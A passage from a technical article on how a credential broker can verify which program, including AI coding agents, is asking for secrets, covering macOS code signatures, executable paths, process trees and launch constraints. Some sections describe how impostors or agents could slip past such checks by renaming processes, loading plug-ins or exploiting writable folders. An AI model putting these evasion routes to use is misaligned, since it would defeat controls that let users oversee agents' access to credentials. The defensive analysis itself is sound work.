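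Liu found that TCC, the macOS permission system, had stored a requirement containing only the cdhash. The compiler produced a slightly different file on every run, even from unchanged source code, so each build had a new cdhash. Giving the program a fixed location and identifier made no difference. Liu solved the problem by creating a certificate on the same Mac and signing every build with it. The requirement then contained the identifier and the certificate's hash, which stayed the same between builds.

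Apple explains that when no authority has signed a certificate, a verifier can be sure that the certificate is the same from one release to the next, but not where it came from. A self-made certificate is therefore enough for Liu, who made both the program and the certificate, but a broker would learn very little from one about an agent that the user downloaded from a stranger.

A program's location can still affect its permissions, even though the designated requirement ignores location. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* tells users to keep the app at the same path, because TCC associates a permission with the path as well as the signature. One reason may be that, according to Liu, an entry in the TCC database names its program by either an identifier or an absolute path. An entry that uses a path might not apply after the program moves, even if the program still satisfies the stored requirement.

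If the build agent had an ad hoc signature, the broker could store its cdhash and ask the user again after each update. The broker could not offer a rule such as "allow future versions from this publisher", because an ad hoc signature does not identify a publisher.

### Bad publishers, stolen keys and old certificates

A Team ID shows who signed a program, but an untrustworthy developer can get one by joining Apple's developer programme for $99 a year. Apple cautions that successful verification means the code is internally consistent, not that it is fit for a particular purpose. For software distributed outside the App Store, Apple's notary service also scans for malicious components and signs a list of the cdhashes it has checked. The scan can catch known malware, but a program that passes may still be one that should not hold a deployment key.

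A signature also depends on the publisher keeping its private key secret. By default, Apple's tools create the key on the developer's Mac and store it in the login keychain, where developers can easily overlook it. Coding agents now run under developers' accounts, so an agent that can run the signing tool may be able to sign programs in the publisher's name unless the keychain asks the user before each use of the key. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the key on a smart card or another hardware token, or by using Apple's cloud-managed certificates, which give them no direct access to the private key.

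If someone steals the key, their program can satisfy all five clauses of the requirement. The broker cannot detect this from the signature alone. A cdhash rule would still reject the program, because the thief cannot give it the cdhash of the approved build.

Certificates also expire, typically a year after Apple issues them, although the period varies by type. When a developer signs a program, Apple's server records the time in a secure timestamp. For Developer ID software, macOS checks that the certificate was valid at that time, so the build agent can keep running after its certificate expires. The publisher needs a new certificate to sign later releases, but these still match the designated requirement because it contains the Team ID rather than the hash of a particular certificate.

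Apple can also revoke a certificate before it expires. Once a Mac receives the revocation, macOS blocks the affected software from opening, as happened with HP's printer software. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Code signatures* (2020), Apple had revoked more than 5.1 million developer certificates in about 13 months. Of these, 12% (roughly 610,000) were revoked because they were compromised, and the rest because they had been replaced.

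The broker should refuse a program whose certificate Apple has revoked, but few revocations result from a compromise, which is a reason not to describe every one to the user as an attack. The broker's developer has to request the revocation check by setting an optional flag in Apple's signing functions, which forces the check regardless of the user's settings. The check matters for an agent that was already running when its certificate was revoked, because blocking a program from opening does not necessarily stop a copy that is already open.

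### Code that runs under another program's signature

Code that a process loads after it starts, such as a plug-in or shared library, runs inside that process and can use its permissions. If the build agent loads a stranger's plug-in, the plug-in can request the deployment key, and the broker will see EXAMPLE123.

macOS can prevent this with *library validation*. Apple's *Disable Library Validation Entitlement* explains that the hardened runtime turns it on by default. The program can then load only libraries and plug-ins that Apple signed or that have the same Team ID as the main executable. Developers who want to support other companies' plug-ins can turn it off with an entitlement. Apple's Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded apps when the user opens them, examines such programs more closely.

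The agent framework OpenClaw turns off library validation for the copy of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, included in its Mac app, but leaves it on for the app's other executables. OpenClaw's *macOS signing* explains that the developers did this because plug-ins installed later may contain machine code that OpenClaw did not sign. The developers argue that validation would not be a meaningful barrier there, because Bun already runs whatever JavaScript a plug-in contains and can start other processes.

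Their argument is sound for Bun, since a plug-in's author could put the same harmful behaviour in JavaScript. But it also means that a broker should not treat a request from that process as coming from OpenClaw's own code. The broker can detect that library validation is off, because the entitlement that disables it is part of the signed data and Apple's newer requirement language can test for it. A rule for the deployment key could therefore exclude any program with that entitlement. Even with validation on, an interpreter can still run a stranger's script under its own signature.

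Ad hoc signing can also weaken this protection. OpenClaw's build script turns off the hardened runtime for ad hoc builds because the app would otherwise crash when it loaded libraries without a matching Team ID. Library validation also does not stop an attacker from exploiting a programming error to insert code into a running process after Gatekeeper has checked the program. Apple gives the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits there.

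These routes limit how much evidence a matching signature provides. Suppose that one impostor in a thousand has a stolen key, but one in twenty can get its code loaded into the build agent. The probability that an impostor passes is then about 0.001 + 0.05, or 0.051, and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.051, or about 20. With library validation on and the plug-in route closed, the ratio would be about 1,000. In this example, restricting what the agent can load strengthens the evidence far more than any improvement in the cryptography would.

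### Windows, Android and Linux

Windows also identifies publishers by their certificates, but several commercial certificate authorities issue them, and Windows has no direct counterpart to the Team ID. A *publisher rule* in AppLocker, a Windows tool for controlling which programs may run, uses the publisher's name from the certificate. It can also require a product name, a file name and a version. The certificate authority checks the publisher's name before issuing the certificate, but the publisher chooses the product and file names. An administrator can set a minimum version to block old releases that the usual designated requirement on a Mac would accept. These rules decide whether a program may start, so a broker that wants the same information about a client has to check the client's signature itself.

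Android requires a signature on every app, but developers can make their own certificates instead of getting them from an outside authority. When an app receives an update, Android checks that the update has the same package name and either a matching certificate or a signed record that the developer has moved to a new key. This establishes continuity, much like Liu's certificate. An app can also reserve a permission for other apps with the same certificate. Android normally gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel can separate apps that belong to the same person.

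Linux distributions usually sign their software packages or the index that lists them. The package manager checks the signature when it installs a program, but a typical Linux system doesn't attach a record of the publisher to the running process. Optional kernel features can fill part of this gap. IMA appraisal can require a valid signature before a program runs, and fs-verity checks parts of a file against stored hashes as the system reads them. Most desktop installations don't use these features to identify ordinary programs.

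A Linux broker can query the package manager to find which package installed a file and whether the file still matches its recorded checksum. But it has to find the file first, and an agent the user installed with a downloaded script may not belong to any package. For many agents on Linux, the executable path is therefore the most specific fact the broker can get about the program.

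## Executable paths: where the program is stored

The executable path is the location of the program file that a process is running, such as /opt/example/agent in the running example. Almost every process has one, including an unsigned Linux agent that belongs to no package. Rules based on the path are also easy to write and read. The weakness of this evidence is that somebody may put a different program at the same path.

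### How the broker gets the path

On Linux, the kernel provides an entry called /proc/PID/exe for each process, where PID is the process's number. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_exe(5)* describes this entry as a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) containing the actual path of the executed program. If the build agent ran on Linux as process 4120, the broker would read /proc/4120/exe and get /opt/example/agent. The broker can also open the program file itself through this link.

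The kernel restricts who may read the link, using the kind of check it applies to debuggers. A broker that runs under its own account normally fails this check for the user's processes, so an administrator has to give the broker an extra privilege.

On macOS, proc_pidpath takes a PID and returns a path. proc_pidpath_audittoken, available since macOS 11, takes an audit token instead. The broker should prefer the audit token because the kernel may have given the PID to another process since the request arrived. Both functions belong to libproc, a library for information about processes. In *How is proc_listallpids supposed to be used?*, Quinn advises developers to use libproc cautiously because it is less compatible between versions than he would like, but adds that it is often better than the alternatives.

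The executable path is different from the command name shown in lists of running programs. A process can change that name, and according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_comm(5)* (2024), each thread (a line of execution within a process) can have a different one. A downloaded script can therefore rename its process to "agent", but /proc/PID/exe will still lead to the interpreter running the script.

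A broker that compares paths only as text can still accept the wrong program. A process in a Linux container can have its own view of the file system, in which /opt/example/agent is a different file from the one the broker would find there. The broker can guard against this by opening the link and checking that the file's device and inode numbers, which together identify a file on Linux, match those of the file at the approved path.

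### Who can write to the location

A path is only as trustworthy as the accounts that can change what it leads to. These include more than the accounts that can write to the file. Someone who can write to a folder can usually rename a file in it and put another file under the old name, and the same applies to every folder further up:

writers(/opt/example/agent) = writers(agent file) ∪ writers(/opt/example) ∪ writers(/opt) ∪ writers(/)

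The symbol ∪ means that the total includes every account in any of the four groups. The owners of the file and folders also count, because an owner can restore write permission after removing it.

If only an administrator can change the agent's file or any of the folders above it, an ordinary program running as user 501 cannot put itself at /opt/example/agent. If the agent is in the user's home folder, any program running as user 501, including the downloaded script and the agent itself, can replace it. An impostor written to pass the path check can then do so as easily as it can copy a label, so the likelihood ratio of a match is about 1. For the protected folder, the ratio is about 100 if one impostor in a hundred can get administrator rights and there is no other way to pass.

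The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2025) makes the same distinction in its advice on restricting which programs may run. It accepts path rules if permissions prevent unauthorised changes to the files, folder contents and the permissions themselves, but it does not accept rules based on file names alone.

A folder's name does not show who can write to it. On current Macs, Homebrew installs programs under /opt/homebrew and gives the user ownership of that folder. Any macOS account in the admin group can add files to the Applications folder without a password, and the Mac owner's account is normally in that group. On Windows, even programs started by an administrator normally run without administrator rights, so they cannot write to C:\Program Files unless the user approves an elevation prompt.

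Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), which decides what may run on a Windows machine, checks the permissions itself. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* explains that when Microsoft added path rules in 2019, it also added a runtime check, on by default, that only administrators can write to the location. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, WDAC compares the location's permissions with a fixed list of administrator accounts and groups. If anyone outside the list can write there, even a custom administrator account, WDAC treats the location as writable by users.

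The broker should do something similar, both at approval and at each later request, because a folder's permissions can change after approval without changing the path.

### Renamed, copied, replaced and linked programs

Suppose the broker stores the path /opt/example/agent, and a stricter version also stores a hash of the program file's contents. The table shows whether a process started after each change would still match.

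| Change | Path | Path and hash |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts the agent through a symbolic link | Still matches | Still matches |
| The user renames or moves the file | No longer matches | No longer matches |
| Someone runs a copy from another folder | Does not match | Does not match |
| An updater replaces the file with a new version | Still matches | No longer matches |
| Someone replaces the file with another program | Still matches | No longer matches |
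| An updater puts the new version in a new folder | No longer matches | No longer matches |

Unlike a designated requirement, a path rule does not distinguish an update from an impostor that replaces the agent. It also rejects the same program when it is moved or copied to another path.

The broker has to follow a symbolic link before storing an executable's path. Claude Code's installer, for example, creates a link in the user's home folder to the current version's file. The user types the link's name, but the kernel reports the file's path, so a rule containing the link's path would never match.

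One file can also have several valid paths. A developer whose tool checks process paths expected to find Safari at /Applications/Safari.app, but a colleague's Mac returned a much longer path under /System/Volumes/Preboot. In *SecCodeCopyPath and /System/Volumes/Preboot/Cryptexes/App/System*, Quinn explains that Apple ships Safari in a separate disk image and makes its contents visible in both places. He shows that a file inside the app has the same inode number at both paths. Apple's code-signing functions work out a path by going up through the folders, and the result depends on which names the kernel has cached. Hard links, which give one file several names, have the same effect. Quinn recommends comparing file identifiers instead of path text.

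The same developer noticed that, for an app, the code-signing function returned the path of the whole app, which is a folder, rather than the path of the executable inside it. A broker that gets one kind of path at approval and the other at the next request will refuse the approved program.

If an updater deletes a running agent's old executable, Linux adds " (deleted)" to the path in /proc/PID/exe, so an exact comparison fails even though the agent has done nothing unusual. The broker can still open the old file through that link and compare its hash with a stored hash. It should not remove the suffix and check the file now at that path, which may not be the one the agent is running.

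### A new folder for every version

Some agents install each update in a folder named after its version. In February 2026 drewolbrich, in *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, described the effect on the Claude agent in Xcode, Apple's programming environment. The developer had accidentally denied the agent access to the Desktop folder and could not find it in System Settings to undo the choice. The TCC database listed the agent under this path:

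/Users/drew/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude

Apple's command for resetting permissions did not accept the path, because it takes an app's bundle identifier, such as com.example.app. The developer deleted the entries from the database directly and restarted the permission service and Xcode. Xcode's older Claude chat assistant could access files on the Desktop, so TCC had treated two features both named Claude as different programs. iClarified (2026) reports that Apple lists the blocked access as a known issue for both Claude and Codex in Xcode 26.3.

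If a later Xcode puts its agent in a folder named after the new version, neither the denial nor any earlier approval will apply to the new path. Losing the denial can be dangerous if the system allows anything that no rule forbids, while losing an approval is inconvenient. Anyone who can copy a program can also escape a path-based denial by running the copy. The broker should therefore use paths to approve programs but not deny them, and refuse or ask the user when no rule matches.

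Claude Code also keeps each version in its own location. *macOS Privacy Permissions*, a page for the TCC database viewer tcc-viewer, shows one Mac with separate entries for versions 2.1.153, 2.1.154, 2.1.158 and 2.1.161, dated from 27 May to 2 June 2026. Of the 364 entries on that Mac, 240 belonged to apps that install each update as a new program file, and 236 were for versions no longer in use. People who have to approve the same agent several times a week will probably stop reading the prompts.

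An administrator can replace the version in a path rule with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text. This adds no protection in a home folder, because any program running as the user can create another folder that matches the pattern. Elsewhere, a wildcard can match more than its author intended. In Microsoft's example, a WDAC rule matches a program in the system folder C:\WINDOWS\CCMCACHE and also one in a similarly named folder inside a user's Downloads. WDAC's check on who can write to the location would reject the program in Downloads, unless an administrator had turned that check off.

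### When macOS uses a path

OpenClaw claims that a permission depends on an app's path and bundle identifier as well as its signature. This conflicts with the advice of Quinn, an Apple engineer, who recommends identifying code by its designated requirement. Apple's account should take priority, since Apple wrote TCC. OpenClaw is also inconsistent within the same page, because it writes in its advice on network permissions that macOS tracks program identity through code signing.

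The path matters mainly for programs that are not apps. A Mac app is a *bundle*, a folder with a standard structure and usually a bundle identifier. A command-line tool is often a single file with no bundle identifier, so its TCC entry needs another name. For organisations that manage permissions on Macs, Apple lets an administrator specify a program by bundle identifier or file path, and the administrator must also supply a code signing requirement in either case. Microsoft's *macOSPrivacyAccessControlItem resource type*, which describes the same settings in Microsoft's management service, uses bundle identifiers for apps and paths for processes or executables.

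The database entries that Liu and drewolbrich found are consistent with a two-step check. TCC looks for an entry under the program's bundle identifier or path, then tests the program's signature against the requirement stored in that entry. Liu's rebuilt program would have failed the second step. A new version of Claude Code would fail the first, even if it has the same publisher's signature as the old version, because TCC finds no entry under the new path. This would explain why Claude Code's entries accumulate.

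This two-step check reduces the danger of an old entry. If an impostor put its program at the path of a deleted version, TCC would find the entry, but the program would still fail the signature requirement.

Interpreters such as Node, which runs JavaScript, can lose permissions in the same way. SynapseAI's *macOS TCC permissions break when node binary path changes during update*, a digest of a bug report, describes OpenClaw losing all its macOS permissions when an upgrade moved Node from a version 24 folder to a version 25 folder. The digest attributes the loss to the new path. That is plausible, but the effect of the path is hard to separate from that of the signature. Copies of Node from Homebrew typically have ad hoc signatures, so an upgrade changes both the path and the identity that TCC stored.

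### A path together with a content hash

Adding a content hash to a path rule lets the broker detect a replaced file. An impostor that overwrites /opt/example/agent passes the path check, but its file has a different hash. SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running software, can match a program by its path and its file's hash together.

*creating PPPC and finding code requirements* (2025), a question on a forum for Mac administrators, includes an example of such a rule for macOS. The administrator wanted to give permissions to restic, a backup program installed through Homebrew. A tool generated a management profile with these two values:

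| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Path | /usr/local/Cellar/restic/0.18.0/bin/restic |
| Code requirement | cdhash 5703c8d7d913bc20bb2e219173cd89267b200400 |

The cdhash prevents another program from taking restic's place and using its permission. But the next version of restic will have a new cdhash and, because Homebrew includes the version in the folder name, a new path. The administrator therefore has to send out a new profile for every update, ideally before the update reaches users. The administrator also asked where the cdhash came from, since Apple's signing tool had reported that restic was "not signed at all". Such a rule can therefore be useful for a program whose publisher provides no signature.

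When a rule checks both the hash and the path, the hash provides most of the assurance because it identifies the program's code. A rule that checked only the hash would accept a copy of the agent in another folder, since the code is the same. Checking the path still helps because many programs load settings or libraries from their own folder. Someone could copy an approved program into a folder with altered settings, which would change its behavior but not its hash. The path check prevents this if only an administrator can write to the approved folder.

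### Chrome's App-Bound Encryption

Chrome on Windows relies on paths to protect cookies, the data that keeps people logged in to websites. Chrome used to encrypt cookies with a Windows feature that protects them from other users of the machine but not from other programs running as the same user, and malware took advantage of this to steal them. In response, Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127, which uses a Windows service with system privileges to check the program that asks for decryption. The service therefore has the same position as the broker in the running example.

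The source code that Chromium (2022), the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes for the service shows how the check works:

1. When Chrome asks the service to encrypt data, the service asks Windows for the path of the calling process. It refuses programs on network drives.
2. It removes the name of the program file from the path. It then removes certain folders from the end, such as one named "Application" or one named after a version.
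3. It stores the shortened path with the encrypted data.
4. When a program asks for decryption, the service shortens that program's path in the same way and compares the two.
5. If they differ, the service refuses the request and writes a warning to the system log.

For a copy of Chrome in C:\Program Files\Google\Chrome\Application, the stored path is C:\Program Files\Google\Chrome. An update that uses a new version folder still matches, so Chrome doesn't need the repeated approvals that Claude Code needs on a Mac. But the service identifies only the installation folder, so any program in that folder passes. Comments in the code show that app.exe and app2.exe in the same folder produce the same stored value.

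Google compares the feature to the macOS keychain, but the keychain tests an app's designated requirement. Google doesn't explain why it chose the path over Chrome's signature. One likely reason is that a path is simple to check and, in a protected folder, gives much of the protection a signature would. Chromium's documentation says the path check is safe only for a program in a "Trusted Path" such as C:\Program Files. Elsewhere, an attacker could easily defeat the check by putting a file in the required location.

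Google claims that the feature makes stealing the cookies harder, not impossible. Malware can no longer get them just by running as the user. It has to gain system privileges or insert code into Chrome, and Google expects security software to notice either of these more easily. Google acknowledges that malware running with administrator rights can bypass the protection, and says that organisations benefit most if their users cannot run downloaded files as administrators.

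### Path rules and publisher rules

In its guidance, Microsoft ranks paths below signatures. Path rules do not give the same guarantees as rules about signers because they depend on "mutable access permissions", which can be changed later. Microsoft considers path rules best suited to organisations where most people do not work as administrators. In its advice for its Defender security software, Microsoft also prefers publisher rules and warns against locations that users can write to.

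Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* recommends publisher rules where possible because they keep working after a file is updated or moved to another folder. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* describes them as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules. Hash rules are the most specific of the three, but someone has to update them whenever the file changes.

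Microsoft gives the example of a department whose servers run software from known publishers and one unsigned program that the organisation wrote itself. The administrator allows the publishers and approves the unsigned program by its hash, which is practical because the program is rarely updated. An agent that updates itself several times a week would need a new hash approved after each update.

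A path rule can suit an unsigned agent if an administrator installs the agent in a protected folder. Linux package managers do this when they put programs in /usr/bin, where normally only the administrator account, root, can write. Using a path rule there means trusting anyone who can install software as root, and the rule still matches after an update. However, an agent running under the user's account cannot update itself there, so the administrator or the package manager has to install each new version, which is inconvenient for a tool that changes every few days.

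## Parent processes: what started the program

A signature, path or hash describes the program that makes a request, but an agent often makes its requests through another program. Suppose the build agent in the running example publishes a release by running a script called deploy.sh, and the script asks the broker for the deployment key. The kernel runs the script in a shell, so the broker sees the shell's facts instead of the agent's:

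| Fact | Approved agent | Process running deploy.sh |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 4120 | 4187 |
| User ID | 501 | 501 |
| Executable path | /opt/example/agent | /bin/zsh |
| Signing identifier | com.example.agent | com.apple.zsh |
| Team ID | EXAMPLE123 | None |

Apple signs the shell as part of macOS, and no ordinary program can write to its folder, so both the signature and the path are reliable. But every zsh script runs under that same signature and path, including one the user downloaded an hour ago. If the broker rejects the shell, the agent cannot publish anything, but accepting the shell means accepting every zsh script the user runs.

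The broker can distinguish the two cases by checking the shell's *parent process*, the process that created it. The kernel records each process's parent, so the broker can also trace the chain further back, to the parent's parent and so on. For deploy.sh, the shell's parent is PID 4120, the approved agent, whereas for a script that the user started by hand, it is a terminal window.

### NoxKey's search for an agent

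NoxKey is a Mac app that keeps developers' secrets in the keychain and gives them to other programs on request. It treats people and agents differently because an agent may copy a secret into a conversation, a log or generated code. Agents that use NoxKey's own MCP server arrive with the calling tool already identified. For requests from shells and scripts, NoxKey's *How We Built Process-Tree Agent Detection* describes this search:

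1. A client connects to NoxKey's local socket, and NoxKey gets the client's PID from the kernel.
2. NoxKey reads that process's name from the kernel's process table.
3. It looks for nine strings in the name, ignoring capital letters: "claude", "cursor", "codex", "windsurf", "copilot", "cody", "aider", "continue" and "tabby".
4. If it finds none of them, it gets the parent's PID and checks the parent's name in the same way.
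5. It stops when a name matches, when it reaches process 1 or after 20 levels. On a Mac, process 1 is launchd, the system program at the top of the process tree.

Over 500 calls, the search took 0.8 milliseconds on average and 1.6 milliseconds at worst, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

When NoxKey detects an agent, it still provides the secret, but through a temporary script that loads the value into the shell's environment, so the value does not appear in the reply the agent reads. NoxKey also refuses to print secrets or export many at once. An agent could still print the environment variable afterwards, so these measures mainly prevent accidental exposure.

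*How We Built Process-Tree Agent Detection*, by JasperNoBoxDev, describes an earlier version of NoxKey in which the command-line tool made the same search before the server did. If the two results differed, NoxKey used the server's. The current version relies on the server alone, which loses nothing because a hostile client could have skipped its own check.

NoxKey claims to catch 95% of agents' real-world access through shells, but gives no method or sample for this figure. Even if the figure is right, the misses are unlikely to be spread evenly, because NoxKey would almost always miss an agent that is not on the list.

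### Where the names go wrong

NoxKey gets the process tree from the kernel, so a client cannot add a false ancestor by writing one into its message. But NoxKey evaluates each ancestor by its name, which is an agent label.

Claude Code is one program it may miss. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a forum post about a memory problem, a developer reports that each new copy of Claude Code appeared in the Mac's Activity Monitor as "2.1.29", which is the program's version number and probably also its file name. If the kernel reports the same name, a search for "claude" finds nothing when someone runs this version in an ordinary terminal. NoxKey's own example has a process called "claude" at the top because the example uses the desktop app.

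Some companies require every program to start through a launcher that applies their security settings. Claude Code's background helpers lose their usual labels in process lists when started this way. Anthropic says this doesn't affect Claude Code, which identifies its own processes "by binary path, never by display name".

The search can also mistake a person for an agent. The developer who reported the memory problem usually had five to eight terminals open inside Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. One was for Claude, another for Git, and most of the rest ran test servers. All of them presumably descend from Cursor, so NoxKey would treat a Git command that the developer typed by hand as an agent's. It would make the same mistake with commands typed in Tabby, a terminal program that shares its name with an unrelated coding assistant.

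These errors are tolerable in NoxKey because a false match only makes a person use the more restricted procedure. Security teams can accept similar errors when they investigate incidents. Microsoft notes that local agents run as ordinary processes, which gives these teams little context about what an agent did. The security software company Elastic publishes a rule that traces alerts back to a generative-AI program among a process's ancestors. A false match there wastes an analyst's time. The broker, however, would release the deployment key on a match. If it matched programs by name, any program with the file name "build-agent" could start a script that received the key.

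### Whether vendors want to be recognised

NoxKey's developer admits that an agent could rename itself, but argues that vendors have no reason to build one that does. Their programs are signed and installed in standard places, and users don't rename them. A vendor that disguised its agent to get around credential controls would attract bad publicity. The developer adds that an agent benefits from being recognized, because it receives the secret in a safer form "instead of being blocked entirely".

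The point about publicity is convincing for established companies. The point about benefits does not fit NoxKey's design, because NoxKey treats callers it fails to recognise as people, who can get secrets in plain form. An agent therefore loses some rights when it is recognised, so a match is fairly credible, but a missing match is weak evidence that the caller is not an agent, as with agents that declare themselves.

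The argument would hold if unrecognised callers received nothing, since an agent would then have to be recognised to do its work. But impostors would have to be recognised too, which would give them a reason to copy the names. The argument doesn't apply to the author of a malicious script in either design, because that author has no reputation to protect.

### Checking each ancestor's signature

The broker can keep NoxKey's walk up the tree and replace the comparison of names with the signature check it already uses for direct requests:

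1. It gets the caller's audit token from the kernel and tests the running program against the requirement it stored when the user approved the agent.
2. If the test fails, it finds the caller's parent and tests that process against the same requirement.
3. It continues upwards until a process passes or it reaches launchd.
4. If no process passes, it refuses the request or asks the user.

This check recognises the approved agent whatever its file is called, and it ignores unrelated programs with similar names. It doesn't fully solve NoxKey's problem, because NoxKey has to detect *any* agent among the ancestors and would need a list of every agent's publisher. The broker needs to recognise only the agents its user has approved.

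The process tree can change while the broker is walking it. If a parent exits after the broker reads its PID and the kernel reuses that PID, the broker will check the wrong program. To guard against this, the broker can reread the caller's parent PID after checking the signature and start over if it has changed. Security software that uses Apple's Endpoint Security interface does not have to look up the parent by PID alone, because the process record it receives includes the parent's audit token.

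A signed ancestor is weaker evidence than a signed caller, because everything the agent starts has the agent as an ancestor. Suppose that the build agent makes four in five of its requests through a shell. One impostor in a thousand has the publisher's stolen signing key, and one in ten is running because the agent started it, perhaps as part of a software package that the agent installed. The two possible rules then compare as follows:

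| Rule | Genuine requests that pass | Impostors that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must ask directly | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |
| The agent may be any ancestor | 100% | 10.1% | About 10 |

The direct rule gives much stronger evidence, but it refuses most of the agent's genuine requests. The broker can improve on the second rule by also checking every process between the caller and the agent. If it expects only a shell there and finds another publisher's agent, it can ask the user.

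### Where the process tree loses the link

Sometimes an ancestor is missing from the tree because it used exec to replace itself with another program. *Low-Level Process Hunting on macOS* (Bradley, 2020) gives the example of the command "sh -c whoami", which asks a shell to print the user's name. On the Mac in the example, sh execs another shell, bash, which execs whoami, so the tree afterwards shows only whoami. Anthropic requires corporate launchers for Claude Code to end by replacing themselves with Claude Code in the same way, so the tree does not show that a launcher ran.

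A process can also outlive its parent. The kernel then makes it a child of process 1, which is launchd on macOS, as Advanced Mac OS X Programming's *Parent and Child Lifetimes* explains. When this happens to an ordinary background task that an agent started, the agent no longer appears in the task's ancestry. NoxKey's walk would reach launchd without finding an agent and classify the task's request as a person's.

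The broker cannot repair this afterwards from the kernel's record. Apple's process record includes the PID of the original parent, but the broker cannot check the signature of a process that no longer exists. The patent application *Process Launch Constraints* notes that a child process likewise cannot determine whether a trusted program started it if its parent has already exited. Software that needs this information has to record it when each process starts. A broker without such a record should treat the caller's origin as unknown and not assume that a person made the request.

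The third break occurs when a program asks a system service to start another program. In the Apple forum thread *How are child processes sandboxed?*, a developer found that a script started by a sandboxed app was restricted like the app, but another app opened with macOS's "open" command was not. John Daniel explains there that "open" launches an app as if the user had double-clicked it, so the new app is not a child of the program that asked for it. XPC services, the helper programs that apps reach through Apple's messaging system, also have launchd as their parent.

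Agents use several of these arrangements. Claude Code has a background service that keeps running after the shell it started from exits, and Anthropic says its background sessions keep running with no terminal attached. The browser starts the part of Claude Code that communicates with Chrome, and the terminal manager tmux starts some other sessions. OpenClaw lets users run its gateway, the central program that handles an agent's messages, as a launchd service instead of a child of the Mac app.

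The broker's check still works if the chain of parent processes breaks above the agent. For example, if a Claude Code session runs under launchd and starts a shell, the shell's parent is still a signed copy of Claude Code. The check fails only when the chain breaks between the agent and the program that makes the request.

### The responsible process

macOS also records a *responsible process* for each process, the one it holds answerable for the other's requests. Tor Arne Vestbø describes an experiment with it in Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, a post on the blog of the Qt programming toolkit. Vestbø wrote a small app that tries to read the user's calendar. When Vestbø opened it from Finder, macOS asked whether the app could have access. When Vestbø started the same app by typing its path into iTerm, a terminal program, macOS asked about iTerm instead.

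The responsible process and the parent are often different. Kendall-Kuppe (2023), in *Protect your Mac app with environment constraints*, a talk for Apple's developers, gives the first three of these cases, and Vestbø's experiment provides the other two:

| How the process starts | Parent | Responsible process |
|---|---|---|
| An app starts a helper | The app | The app |
| That helper starts a second helper | The first helper | The app |
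| An app connects to its own XPC service | launchd | The app |
| A user types the program's path in iTerm | The shell | iTerm |
| A user opens an app from Finder | launchd | The app itself |

In the third case, the responsible process supplies a link that is missing from the process tree. Quinn wrote in *?? > launchd > xpc > new_program* that a developer could not reliably find out which app caused launchd to start a program. macOS tracked this through its responsibility mechanism, but Quinn knew of no public way to read it at the time. Apple's Endpoint Security records now include the responsible process's audit token. Chromium also calls a system function that returns the responsible process for a PID, but Chromium's own source code declares that function, which suggests that Apple does not publish it for general use.

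The responsible process is good evidence for a desktop agent because it links the agent's helpers to one app, but it is poor evidence for an agent that the user starts in a terminal. In that case, the terminal program is by default responsible for the build agent, deploy.sh and the downloaded script, so the broker could not tell them apart.

A program can also opt out of being held responsible for the processes it starts. Vestbø found that the debugger LLDB does this, and added the same feature to Qt Creator, a programming environment. Until then, macOS had held Qt Creator responsible for every program its users were testing, so Qt Creator had to include an explanation of why it might need access to users' contacts and photos. Xcode may do something similar for its Claude agent, since the permission database drewolbrich inspected listed the agent separately.

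Cursor lacks this separation. In the bug report *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"*, a Cursor helper program starts a tool that connects agents to Xcode, and macOS asks the user to give "cursor-vscode" access to Xcode. The prompt returns after restarts and sometimes several times in one session. According to the report, the cause is the helper's signing identity, since its identifier is com.github.Electron.helper, the default for apps built with the Electron framework. Other Electron apps may use the same identifier, so a broker that checks a responsible process needs its Team ID as well.

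### Launch constraints

The broker examines ancestry after a program has started, when the evidence may already be gone. With Apple's *launch constraints*, by contrast, a developer includes rules about the program, its parent and its responsible process in the program's signature. According to Apple's *Defining launch environment and library constraints*, macOS tests all these rules when a process tries to start the program, and does not run it if any of them fails.

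Suppose the build agent's publisher replaces deploy.sh with a small signed program, deploy-helper, which requests the deployment key. The publisher can adapt Apple's sample constraint to limit the helper's parent:

```xml
<dict>
  <key>team-identifier</key>
  <string>EXAMPLE123</string>
  <key>signing-identifier</key>
  <string>com.example.agent</string>
</dict>
```

Both conditions have to be true, so only a program with the build agent's Team ID and signing identifier can start the helper. If the downloaded script tries to run the helper, macOS will block the launch. The broker then only has to check that its caller is the publisher's deploy-helper. It no longer matters whether the agent exits before the request arrives, because macOS checked the parent at launch.

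Kendall-Kuppe demonstrated a parent constraint on a helper that could read and change an app's iCloud data. At first, anyone could run the helper from the terminal and reach the data. With the constraint added, the app could still start the helper, but trying to start it from the terminal failed and produced a crash report. macOS has enforced such constraints since version 13.3.

The constraint above would also accept a test build of the agent. The publisher can prevent this by adding a *validation category*, Apple's code for how a developer signed a program. Category 6 means Developer ID and category 3 means a development certificate.

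If the publisher once shipped deploy-helper without a constraint, any program can still start that old version, and a broker that checks only the Team ID and identifier will accept its signature. The publisher can close this gap by giving the constrained helper a new signing identifier.

A launch constraint is part of the signature of the program it protects, so the publisher cannot add one to Apple's shell or to someone else's copy of Node. Launch constraints therefore don't protect an agent that does its work through ordinary scripts until its publisher moves the sensitive step into a signed program. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why launch constraints can crash apps* (2024), they also stop working if the Mac's owner turns off System Integrity Protection, which prevents even administrators from changing protected parts of macOS.

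### Background services with many clients

Apple does not support responsible-process constraints for background services that launchd manages. In the forum thread *XPC Service Installed Outside App Doesn't Set Responsible*, a developer had installed such a service outside an app and required the app to be its responsible process. macOS 15.7.1 blocked the service from starting because the system treated the service as its own responsible process.

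Quinn explained that several programs can connect to one background service. The first client causes launchd to start the process, and later clients connect to that same process, so no single client can be responsible for it. If a constraint checked only the first client, the others would connect unchecked.

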